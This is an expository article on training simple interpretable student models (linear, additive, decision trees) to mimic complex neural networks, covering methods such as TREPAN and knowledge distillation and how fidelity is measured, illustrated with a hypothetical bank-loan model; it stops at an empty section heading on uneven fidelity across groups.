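# Explaining complex models with simpler student models, and the limits of their fidelity

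## What is an interpretable student model, and what is it for?

An interpretable student model is a small, readable model that researchers train to reproduce the predictions of a larger model, called the *teacher*, that is too complicated to read. Researchers ordinarily fit a model to true outcomes, but they fit a student to the teacher's predictions and then read it to find out how the teacher behaves. The practice dates from the 1990s and has since been called rule extraction, model distillation and surrogate modelling, among other names. The teacher is usually a neural network, which computes each prediction through so many small weighted sums that nobody can follow the calculation from start to finish.

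Take an imaginary bank that uses a neural network to decide on loan applications. The network takes in forty facts about an applicant (its *features*) and returns "approve" or "refuse". It contains a hundred thousand weights, and a printout of them would be no help to a loan officer. So an analyst runs 10,000 old applications through the network, records each decision, and fits to those decisions a tree with only three tests in it:

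- Applicant missed a payment in the past two years, and debts exceed 20% of income: refuse.
- Applicant missed a payment, but debts are 20% of income or less: approve.
- No missed payment, and income is below 25,000: refuse.
- No missed payment, and income is 25,000 or more: approve.

Suppose the tree and the network make the same decision on 9,200 of the next 10,000 applications. That 92% agreement is the tree's *fidelity*, which measures how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. *Accuracy* instead compares predictions with what really happened, in this case whether borrowers repaid. A faithful tree can therefore be inaccurate, because it copies the network's mistakes, such as turning away good borrowers.

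The wider term *proxy* covers any model that people study in place of another, whether or not they trained it on the other's predictions. It includes every student that someone studies to understand its teacher. It also includes a small language model that a researcher examines to learn about a large one, even if the small model was never trained on the large one's output.

### Linear models, additive models and decision trees

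Most students come from one of three families. A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

For the bank, this might be 1.0 + 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.03 × (debt as a percentage of income), with approval for any score above zero. Each weight is easy to interpret. One missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points for every applicant, and an extra 40,000 of income raises it by the same amount.

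An *additive model* keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

score = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

The income curve might climb steeply up to 30,000 and then go flat, which no single weight could express. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, call these curves *feature shapes* and contrast them with *attributions*, which are single numbers for how much a feature contributes. A reader cannot rebuild a curve from one attribution read off it.

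Both families become harder to read as the number of terms grows. Forty weights fit on a page, but several hundred are too many to hold in mind. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the usual working rule that compact models with fewer features and fewer *interactions* are easier to understand and audit. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when debt matters more for applicants on low incomes. An additive model can include an interaction by adding a term h₁₂(x₁, x₂), but the reader must then interpret a surface instead of a curve, and forty features make 780 possible pairs. Tan and colleagues mostly leave such terms out of their students for this reason, even though including them can bring the student closer to the teacher.

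A *decision tree* makes a prediction by applying a sequence of tests to an input. In the definition used in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), each internal node holds a condition of the form xᵢ ≤ t, meaning "feature i is at most t". At each node, an input goes left if it meets the condition and right if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The list of conditions along this path explains the prediction. Trees handle interactions between features without any special term, because a later test applies only to the inputs that earlier tests sent there. In the bank's tree, debt matters only for applicants who have missed a payment.

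Large decision trees are hard to read, and a full tree roughly doubles in size with each level. A tree with four levels of tests has 15 internal nodes, one with eight has 255, and one with twenty has over a million. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Bastani and colleagues tested readability on people, using a tree of 31 nodes, 15 of them internal. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to work out, for example, what change to a patient's data would alter the prediction. The students found the trees at least as easy to use as the other readable models tested, but people without that background, such as loan officers, might not have done as well.

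Node counts are also a rough guide, because a node can hold more than one condition. Craven and Shavlik allowed tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", so they counted the symbols in each tree as well as its nodes. The nodes in Frosst and Hinton's (2017) *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* are much more complex, since each one applies a weight to every pixel of an image. The tree has eight levels of tests, so a person can trace one classification through eight patterns of weights, but the whole tree is harder to understand.

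### Explaining the teacher, replacing it, or learning about the world

The bank's analyst could want the tree for any of three purposes, which people often confuse because the training looks the same for all three.

If the purpose is to explain the teacher, the network stays in use and the tree goes on file for the credit committee. The student has to reproduce the network's decisions, including the faulty ones. For example, Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on pneumonia patients' records in which medical experts had divided continuous measurements, such as breathing rate, into a few bins. They trained additive students on the network's outputs but gave them the original measurements. The students' curves had steps at the experts' cut points. These steps came from how the network's data had been prepared, and a student built for explanation should show them.

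If the purpose is replacement, the bank switches the network off and lets the tree decide. Accuracy and running cost then matter most, and fidelity is only a means to them. There is also no longer any doubt that the tree explains the decisions, because it makes them. Frosst and Hinton had this use in mind. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A tree trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45%, and one trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions reached 96.76%. Replacing the network with the better tree therefore lowers accuracy by about two and a half percentage points. Often the replacement doesn't need to be readable. For example, developers of large language models release smaller versions distilled from larger ones, and these are neural networks too.

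The remaining purpose is to learn about the world the data came from, for instance what kind of borrower repays. Craven and Shavlik mention scientific discovery as a reason to want comprehensible models. Frosst and Hinton give a small example from the board game Connect4. They used a network to help train a tree to predict the winner from the position of the pieces. The tree's first test separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and they concluded that games fall into two distinct types. That conclusion is justified only if the tree resembles the network and the network captured something true of Connect4. The tree predicted the result correctly for 80.6% of positions, against 78.6% for the best tree they trained without a network, so it had certainly picked up something. But Vidal and Ferry point to what the statistician Leo Breiman called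 the Rashomon effect, which is that on many real tasks several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Another network, just as good at the game, might have led to a tree with a different first test.

Questions about the world can be answered more directly by training the readable model on outcomes instead of the teacher's predictions. This model can have the same features and the same kind of curves as a student, but it describes the outcomes rather than the teacher. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of model to audit risk scores whose workings were secret or only partly known. They trained one additive model to predict the score and another to predict what later happened, then studied where the two differed.

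Their clearest example is a Chicago Police Department score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department released sixteen features and said the score used eight of them. The student's curves were flat for the eight unused features, which included race and sex. The model trained on outcomes gave those features some weight. An analyst who had only the outcome model and treated it as an explanation of the score would have concluded that the score used race.

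*Distill-and-Compare* also examines a real lender, the online company Lending Club, using loans issued between 2007 and 2011. In the model trained on defaults, a home mortgage raised the predicted risk more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The effect was much weaker in the student trained on the lender's own ratings. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its ratings cautiously and with some delay, but they add that a gap between the two models can have several causes and that only further tests could identify the right one.

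### Global and local students

The bank's tree is a *global student*, a single model fitted to the teacher over all inputs. It is also called a global surrogate, as in the Alan Turing Institute's *Global Surrogates*. A *local student* covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Suppose the network has refused an applicant. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs them through the network, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients then suggest which parts of her application mattered to the decision. LIME, the best-known local method, works this way, as *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes.

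Local students usually match the teacher better on a single case, because a curved surface is nearly flat over a small area. They take more human effort, because each new case needs a new student and someone has to read it. Tan and colleagues (2018) also doubt that local explanations can always be combined into a consistent whole. A local student may be enough for the applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, but a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general needs a global one. Global students are the main subject here.

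### From rule extraction to distillation

Attempts to turn trained neural networks into readable rules go back to the late 1980s. Many early algorithms worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training method. Others assumed that each unit in the network behaves roughly like an on-off switch, and Craven and Shavlik had found that these algorithms tended to produce rule sets far too complex to understand. Their own algorithm, TREPAN, the main contribution of Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis, grew a tree from the network's answers to inputs. It didn't use anything inside the network, so it could in principle work on any kind of teacher. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right for 84.5% of test patients, the TREPAN tree for 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the data by a standard algorithm for 71.0%. The TREPAN tree gave the same answer as the network for 94.1%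 of test patients.

The same procedure came back in the 2000s for a different purpose, to save memory and computing time. The most accurate classifiers of the time were often ensembles, collections of hundreds or thousands of models that predict jointly, and they were too large and slow for a hearing aid or a large search engine. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) described how to compress such an ensemble into a smaller and faster model. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) showed that neural networks with few layers could learn functions that only networks with many layers had learned before.

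*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its usual name, distillation. In one of the paper's experiments, the averaged predictions of ten speech-recognition networks labelled 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 60.8% for a single network distilled from the ten and 58.9% for a single network with ordinary training. The paper also proposes that the knowledge passed from teacher to student is the teacher's mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the machinery that computes it. This definition is enough when the student only has to replace the teacher, but someone who wants an explanation may care a good deal about the machinery.

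From about 2017, researchers joined the two lines of work by using the methods and vocabulary of distillation for the older purpose of interpreting a network. The shared term "distillation" still causes confusion. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, defines model distillation as a class of explanation methods and notes that Hinton and his co-authors used the same term for compressing several networks into one. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) treats efficiency and interpretability as separate applications of one technique and observes that basic questions about both remain largely open, including how far a given model can be distilled.

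### Two open questions

Sometimes a student cannot match its teacher. When Tan and colleagues tried to copy COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, every student they trained had a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. More flexible students did no better, and a statistical test suggested that the public data lacked features the score depended on. In other cases the data are complete, but the student is too small or has the wrong structure to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

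Researchers disagree about what a close match between student and teacher shows. Bastani and colleagues write that a tree which approximates the teacher well "mirrors the computation" that the teacher performs, so a data scientist can find the teacher's faults by inspecting the tree. Frosst and Hinton, in the same year, describe a tree that copies the network's input-output function "but works in a completely different way". Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation*, ask whether a distilled model should give a similar prediction for a similar reason. The first test in the bank's tree concerns missed payments. The tree matched the network on 92% of applications, but that does not establish whether missed payments affect the network's predictions at all.

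## How is a student trained on a teacher's predictions?

The analyst who built the bank's tree had to choose which applications to use, what to record from the network, how large the tree could be and how to check it. Different choices can produce different trees from the same network.

### Choosing the inputs

The *distillation set* is the collection of inputs on which the analyst queries the teacher. The teacher's training data is the obvious source, but the inputs don't need known outcomes, because the teacher's predictions serve as the labels. The bank could therefore include applicants who never took out a loan, even though nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of molecular biology, where DNA sequences are plentiful but biologists have characterised only some of them. An analyst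 can also generate synthetic inputs, since the teacher returns a prediction for any input in the right format.

A small student cannot match a complicated teacher everywhere, so the mix of training inputs influences where it matches best. If nearly all the applications come from salaried employees, a tree with three tests will probably use all three on them and may describe the network's predictions for the self-employed badly. Craven considers sampling evenly from all possible inputs, which suits someone who wants an equally good description everywhere, and sampling inputs in proportion to how often they occur, which gives a better description of common cases. He chose the second policy because he expected that no small tree would match a network everywhere.

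Before fitting the tree, the analyst sets aside some inputs to measure fidelity. These should be real even if the distillation set is partly synthetic, because the bank wants to know how well the tree matches the network on the applications it receives.

### The objective and the size limit

Write t(x) for the teacher's prediction on input x, s(x) for the student's, and P for the distribution of inputs. The analyst looks for the student that minimises

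E[ ℓ(t(x), s(x)) ] + λ · C(s), with x drawn from P.

The function ℓ measures how far apart two predictions are. If ℓ is 1 when the predicted classes differ and 0 when they match, the first term is the expected disagreement, the share of inputs for which the student and teacher predict different classes. C(s) measures the student's complexity, for example by counting the tests in a tree, and λ is the penalty per unit of complexity. In practice, the analyst replaces the expectation with an average over the distillation set.

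Suppose a tree with 15 tests would agree with the bank's network on 95% of applications, while the tree with three tests agrees on 92%. The twelve extra tests raise agreement by three percentage points, an average of 0.25 points (0.0025) per test. The objective therefore favours the larger tree if λ is below 0.0025 and the smaller one if λ is above it.

Many methods set a fixed size limit instead of penalizing size. Vidal and Ferry describe both approaches for linear models, where researchers either cap the number of features with non-zero weights or add a penalty for each one. A cap is easier to explain to a reader who can follow one page of rules but not ten. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, let users control the length of each rule, how closely it must match the teacher and how many inputs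 it must cover.

Finding the best student within a size limit can be very hard. A linear model can use any of about 1.1 trillion subsets of forty features, although exact solvers now handle some linear problems with thousands of features. Tree-growing algorithms usually use a *greedy* search. They try every feature and threshold, keep the pair that best separates the teacher's predictions, and repeat the search on each side of that split without revising earlier splits. A greedy tree may therefore match the teacher less well than the best tree of the same size.

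### Classes, probabilities or raw scores

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. The analyst can fit the student to the teacher's chosen class (a *hard label*) or to its full set of probabilities or scores (a *soft label*). Some systems return only hard labels. Hard labels discard information, since an applicant whom the network approves with probability 0.51 gets the same label as one it approves with probability 0.99.

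A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the only feature, x, takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the teacher predicts approval when its probability of approval is above 0.5. The student is a decision tree with a single test.

| x | Teacher's probability | Teacher's class | Tree fitted to classes | Tree fitted to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | refuse | refuse | 0.05, refuse |
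| 2 | 0.45 | refuse | refuse | 0.53, approve |
| 3 | 0.55 | approve | approve | 0.53, approve |
| 4 | 0.60 | approve | approve | 0.53, approve |

A tree fitted to the classes splits between 2 and 3, separating refusals from approvals, and agrees with the teacher on all four inputs.

A tree fitted to the probabilities predicts the average probability on each side of its split, and the usual criterion is to minimise the sum of squared errors. A split between 2 and 3 gives averages of 0.25 and 0.575 and a total error of 0.081, mostly because the tree predicts the same value for 0.05 and 0.45. A split between 1 and 2 makes the left side exact and the right side average 0.533, which reduces the error to 0.012. A split between 3 and 4 gives an error of 0.14. The tree therefore splits between 1 and 2, and it agrees with the teacher on only three of the four classes.

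The first tree accurately shows where the teacher's decision changes, and the second accurately shows where its probability changes most. An applicant refused at x = 2 needs the first tree to find out what would have led to approval, because the second would wrongly suggest that the teacher had approved the application. But a risk manager who reads only the first tree would miss the largest jump in the teacher's probability.

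Raw scores stretch differences in probability near 0 and 1. In a two-class problem, the score can be the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The four inputs then have scores of −2.94, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.41. The best split is again between 1 and 2, but by a wider margin. Its error is 0.19, compared with 3.78 for a split between 2 and 3.

Craven fitted a decision tree to the choices of a neural network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimated the value of stopping at the next floor and the value of continuing, then chose the action with the higher value. The tree used only four tests and made the same choice as the network in 89.4% to 91.9% of situations, depending on the traffic pattern. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions about equally. Craven suggested that a third label, "either", might describe the network better than forcing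 every near-tie into one of two classes.

### The distillation loss and its temperature

When the student learns by small adjustments to its weights, as neural networks and *soft decision trees* do, the analyst can train it on all the class probabilities at once. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write out the loss that Hinton and his co-authors proposed for this purpose:

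L = α · L_true + (1 − α) · L_teacher

L_teacher = −τ² · Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

L_true is the ordinary loss for predicting the true outcomes, and α sets how much it counts. The sum runs over the classes, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class j after *temperature scaling*. This means dividing every raw score zⱼ by the temperature τ before converting the scores into probabilities:

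pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

Suppose the bank's network chose between approving an application, referring it to a person and refusing it, and gave these options scores of 6, 2 and 0 for one applicant. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, so a student could achieve a low loss even if it matched the last two poorly. At τ = 4 they become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the loss now depends more on whether the student learns that the network scores referral above refusal. The factor τ² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, so that changing τ doesn't change the balance between the two parts of the loss.

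At very high temperatures, minimising L_teacher is nearly equivalent to minimising the squared error between the student's and teacher's raw scores, with every class counting equally. A small student may then waste capacity on matching classes to which the teacher gives very low scores. For a student much smaller than its teacher, Stanton and colleagues suggest a moderate temperature, such as 4, so that training focuses on the classes the teacher scores highest.

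Someone who wants to explain the teacher should normally set α to zero, because any weight on the true outcomes rewards the student for correcting the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues did this in their main experiments because they were studying fidelity.

### How TREPAN draws extra queries

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has fewer examples for choosing each test as the tree gets deeper. If 1,000 training examples reach the first test and every test splits them evenly, only about 60 remain on each branch after four levels to guide the choice of the next test. The analyst can generate more inputs that reach that branch and have the teacher label them, as Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm does.

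TREPAN begins by replacing the true labels on the teacher's training examples with the teacher's predictions. The tree starts as a single leaf, and TREPAN repeatedly chooses a leaf to expand. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which tree and teacher agree. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs and matches the teacher on 90% of them scores 0.03. One that receives 10% and matches on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The method spends a limited number of tests where they could remove the most disagreement.

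TREPAN makes sure it has enough examples at the chosen leaf to select a good test. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000, counting both training examples and new queries. Each new query must satisfy every condition on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. For the leaf "missed a payment, and debts exceed 20% of income" in the bank's tree, TREPAN sets the missed payment, draws a debt ratio from the part of the ratio's estimated distribution above 20%, and draws every other feature from that feature's own distribution. It estimates these distributions from the training data, using the frequency of each value for categorical features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones.

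Drawing each feature's value separately ignores the relationships between features, so a query might combine a very low income with an enormous mortgage. In his thesis, Craven tried to reduce this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, whenever a statistical test showed that the distributions there differed from those higher in the tree. This made almost no difference to fidelity in his experiments.

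TREPAN then chooses a test. It starts with the best single-feature test and tries to extend it into an *m-of-n* test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For the bank, a test might be "at least two of these three: missed a payment, debts above 20% of income, income below 25,000". An ordinary tree needs five tests to express this rule. At each step, the search adds a condition and either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one, as long as this improves the separation between the teacher's classes. The 1995 version follows the best extension at each step, while the thesis version keeps two candidates.

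These tests make it harder to draw queries, because an input can pass them in several ways. Craven gives an example in which x₁ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and x₂ is equally likely to be true or false. To reach the node, an input must have x₁ > 0.4 and meet at least one of two conditions, x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ = true. Given that x₁ exceeds 0.4, the first condition holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one condition to enforce, with chances in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws the remaining values without enforcing the other. Both conditions then hold in 40% of the queries, but under the same distributions they would hold for only 25% of the inputs that reach the node. The queries at such a node are therefore a distorted sample of the inputs that reach it, even if the estimated distributions are right.

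TREPAN keeps a node as a leaf if it estimates with high confidence that nearly all the node's inputs belong to one class. The settings in the 1995 paper require 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do. By the formula in the thesis, 52 inputs are enough if all of them have the same label. Growth also stops when the tree reaches its limit of 15 tests. The thesis adds a final simplification that merges any branches whose leaves all predict the same class.

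Craven and Shavlik tested the method on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Party of US members of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

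On the promoter task, the trees matched the true labels slightly more often than they matched the networks they were fitted to. On protein-coding DNA, a standard algorithm trained on the true labels produced trees that were slightly less accurate than TREPAN's and had 155 tests on average, more than fifteen times as many. Even when each condition within a test is counted separately, TREPAN's trees had 36, compared with 155 for the standard algorithm.

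Craven later repeated the experiments with parts of the algorithm switched off. Without extra queries, fidelity clearly fell for heart disease, promoters and a task on stress in English words, but hardly changed for protein-coding DNA and voting. For heart disease and promoters, trees built without extra queries often became less faithful as they grew. When he drew queries evenly from all possible inputs, fidelity fell on three of the six tasks. It fell most on diagnosing telephone faults, because TREPAN used its tests on parts of the input space where real cases seldom occur.

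### Model extraction by active sampling

Bastani and colleagues also draw fresh inputs at every node, but they first fit one model to the distribution of all the training inputs. Their model is a *mixture of Gaussians*, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within each cluster, but because the clusters have different centres, the synthetic inputs keep some of the relationships that TREPAN loses by drawing each feature separately. For example, one cluster might contain high incomes with large mortgages and another low incomes with small mortgages.

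The tree again starts as a single leaf. To decide where to split, the algorithm uses the *Gini impurity*, which is zero when the teacher gives every input at a node the same class and grows as the classes become more mixed. For inputs satisfying the conditions C on the path to a node, the weighted version is

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[t(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C].

The gain from a test is the node's weighted impurity minus those of its two children, and the algorithm expands the leaf with the largest available gain. If half of all inputs reach a leaf, and the teacher approves half of those, the leaf's weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A leaf with the same mix but only 2% of inputs has a weighted impurity of 0.01, so even a perfect test there gains little. As in TREPAN, common inputs get most of the tree's tests, but each test here uses only one feature.

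Sampling at a deep node could be slow. An older method, the "born-again" tree of Breiman and Shang, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches it, collecting 1,000 examples takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm draws only inputs that reach the node. The conditions on the path limit each feature to an interval, and together these intervals form a box. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies inside the box, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve within the interval. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples per node to explain a model of diabetes risk and 200 for a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

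Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm that draws no new inputs, on all twelve combinations of task and teacher they tested, though often by a small margin. Most of the classification results are *F₁ scores*, which combine two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, rather than agreement rates. For neural-network teachers, the scores were 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. The largest gap in F₁, 0.900 against 0.818, came with a random forest as the teacher on the prostate data, which cover only 97 patients. The one result reported as an agreement rate was 81.3% against 78.6%, for a controller that drives a car up a hill.

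Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples at each node, their tree will almost certainly agree on nearly all inputs with the tree that the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. The proof assumes that the best test at each node is unique and that inputs come from the fitted distribution. It does not establish how closely the tree grown from unlimited data matches the teacher. If matching the teacher takes a hundred tests and the tree is limited to fifteen, more samples will only make the algorithm more likely to produce the same inadequate tree.

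In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) depart from Craven by sampling queries evenly across the range of the observed data. Their main concern is that the tree can change from one random sample to the next, so they repeat the search for each split many times and keep the most frequent result. Their proof that the splits stabilize relies on even sampling, which they report works well with fewer than 20 continuous features. But Craven's heart-disease task had only 13 features, five of them continuous, and even sampling still lowered fidelity on real patients. A tree can therefore be stable across samples but match the teacher poorly on the inputs the teacher usually receives.

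## What does a fidelity score measure, and how high is high enough?

The bank's tree agreed with the network on 92% of new applications. That figure is hard to judge on its own because it doesn't measure how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and a student that had learned nothing might have scored almost as well.

### Agreement, R-squared and KL divergence

The *agreement rate* is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher choose the same class. An analyst can calculate it for any classifier, even one that returns only its decision, but it ignores how confident each model is. A student that gives an approval probability of 0.51 agrees with a teacher that gives 0.99 but disagrees with one that gives 0.49.

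*R-squared* suits numerical outputs such as probabilities, scores or prices. It compares the student's squared errors with the spread of the teacher's outputs:

R² = 1 − E[(t(x) − s(x))²] / Var(t(x))

R² is 1 when the student matches the teacher exactly and 0 when the student always returns the teacher's average output. It does not account for the threshold at which a decision changes. It also depends on how varied the test inputs are. Suppose a student's estimates of annual medical bills typically differ from the teacher's by 5,000. If the teacher's estimates have a standard deviation of 20,000, R² is 0.94. Among patients with more similar bills, where the standard deviation is 6,000, errors of the same size give an R² of 0.31.

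*KL divergence* compares the full sets of class probabilities. For one input it is

KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class j. Stanton and colleagues average it over the test inputs and report it beside the agreement rate. It is zero for identical probabilities and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is 0.0008 when the teacher's probability of approval is 0.51 and the student's is 0.49, and 1.57 when the student's is 0.99. Mistakes about unlikely classes add little. If the teacher gives three options probabilities of 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, a student that swaps the last two has a divergence of only 0.035. But one input can also ruin the average, because the divergence is infinite if the student gives zero probability to a class that the teacher considers possible. This happens easily with decision trees, where a leaf may contain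 only refusals.

These measures can rank students in opposite orders. The previous section compared two one-test trees for the same four inputs, one fitted to the teacher's classes and the other to its probabilities. If every leaf reports the teacher's average probability there, the trees score as follows:

| Measure | Tree fitted to classes | Tree fitted to probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (higher is better) | 100% | 75% |
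| R² (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Average KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.006 |

An analyst who reported only one measure could present either tree as better. The agreement rate is the natural choice for readers interested in decisions, and R² or KL divergence for those interested in risk estimates.

### Baselines

If the network rejects 95% of applications, a tree with no tests that rejects every application matches the network's output 95% of the time without explaining any of its decisions.

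Real teachers can be this lopsided. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained teachers on four standard data sets. Their neural networks predicted the more common class in 62% to 92% of cases. A logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) for deaths in intensive care predicted survival in 96% of cases, so a student that always predicted survival would have had a fidelity of 96%.

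*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement rate for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), with C = Σₖ P(t = k) · P(s = k)

A is the agreement rate. C is the agreement that would result if the student kept its overall rates of approval and refusal but ignored everything about the applicant. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The bank's 92% could correspond to very different values, depending on how often the two models refuse:

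| Share refused by both network and tree | Agreement of a student that refuses everyone | Chance agreement, C | κ when agreement is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

When the tree and the network each refuse 95% of applicants, the tree matches the network less often than a student that refuses everyone, and it approves only one in five of the applicants the network approves. The analyst could show this without kappa by reporting agreement separately for the network's approvals and refusals.

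Balagopalan and colleagues also use the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. As a fidelity score, it is the probability that the student scores a random input from the teacher's positive class higher than a random input from its negative class. A student that gives every input the same score gets 50%, because ties count as half, no matter how unevenly the teacher splits inputs between the classes.

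### Comparison with an unrelated teacher

A student can match its teacher much more often than chance and still have learned little about that particular teacher. Two models that are usually right must usually agree, even if neither was trained on the other. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 75% and 95% models must both be right on at least 70% of inputs, so they agree at least that often. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, because both can be right on at most 55% and both wrong on at most 5%. The 75% model therefore agrees with the 95% model more often than the 55% model does, only because it is more accurate.

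To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second teacher independently and distil a student from it by the same procedure. They then measure how well each student matches the original teacher. In their experiments on image classifiers, the second teacher's student often matched the original teacher nearly as well as the student trained to copy it.

The bank would do this by training another network on the same loan records and fitting another three-test tree to it. If the new tree agrees with the original network on 91% of applications, only one percentage point of the original tree's 92% is specific to the network it is supposed to explain. Any decent model of these loans would achieve the other 91 points.

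A difference can be small because the two networks make nearly identical decisions, in which case even perfect students of each would score almost the same. The analyst should therefore also measure how often the networks agree. If they agree on 99% of applications, the original tree had little to learn that was specific to its own network, but if they agree on only 85%, a small difference means the tree has missed much of what distinguishes one network from the other.

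### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose the bank's network predicts repayment correctly for 85% of borrowers and the tree agrees with it on 92%. With that fidelity score, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 77%, if the network was right every time they disagreed, to 93%, if the network was wrong every time they disagreed.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the two separately for linear students of neural networks that predict a number. His *linearity score* is the R² between the network's predictions and those of the linear model that best approximates it. He compared each student with the network and with a linear model trained on the true outcomes.

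As a check, Eshbaugh generated data from y = x · sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network predicted y with an R² of 0.98, while both linear models scored about −0.01, and so did the linearity score. (R² can fall below zero on new data, when a model does worse than predicting the average.)

Data on medical insurance costs gave a more surprising result:

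| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear student against the network's predictions (linearity score) | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained directly on true costs, against true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear student against true costs | 0.67 |

The student matched the network closely, yet it predicted costs worse than an ordinary linear model trained without the network. The network outperformed the ordinary model because it captured patterns that no linear model can express, and the student could have missed exactly those patterns and still scored 0.92 for fidelity. Reading the student's weights would therefore not reveal why the network predicts well.

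That explains why the student did worse than the network, but not why it did so much worse than the direct linear model. If both linear models were the best fits on a large sample, the student could do worse than the direct model only by copying the part of the network's error that is linear in the features. A gap of 0.11 would then mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A trained network seldom has such an easily corrected fault, so part of the gap may come from the fitting procedure or the particular test data. Eshbaugh writes that students did worse than direct linear models in several cases, but he reports figures showing this only for the insurance data.

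Eshbaugh also trained models of Californian house prices on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in those districts and in the richest 10%. In the middle group, the student's typical error in predicting prices was 38% larger than the network's, but in the richest districts it was 9% smaller. The network was much less accurate in the richest districts, although the student matched it about as closely as before. In the poorest 10% of districts, the linearity score fell to 0.29. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network's more curved behaviour there, though a narrower range of predicted prices would also lower R².

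These results are a reason not to treat high fidelity as evidence that a linear student has found what makes the network accurate. The student can still be used to describe the network, including its mistakes.

### Uneven fidelity across groups

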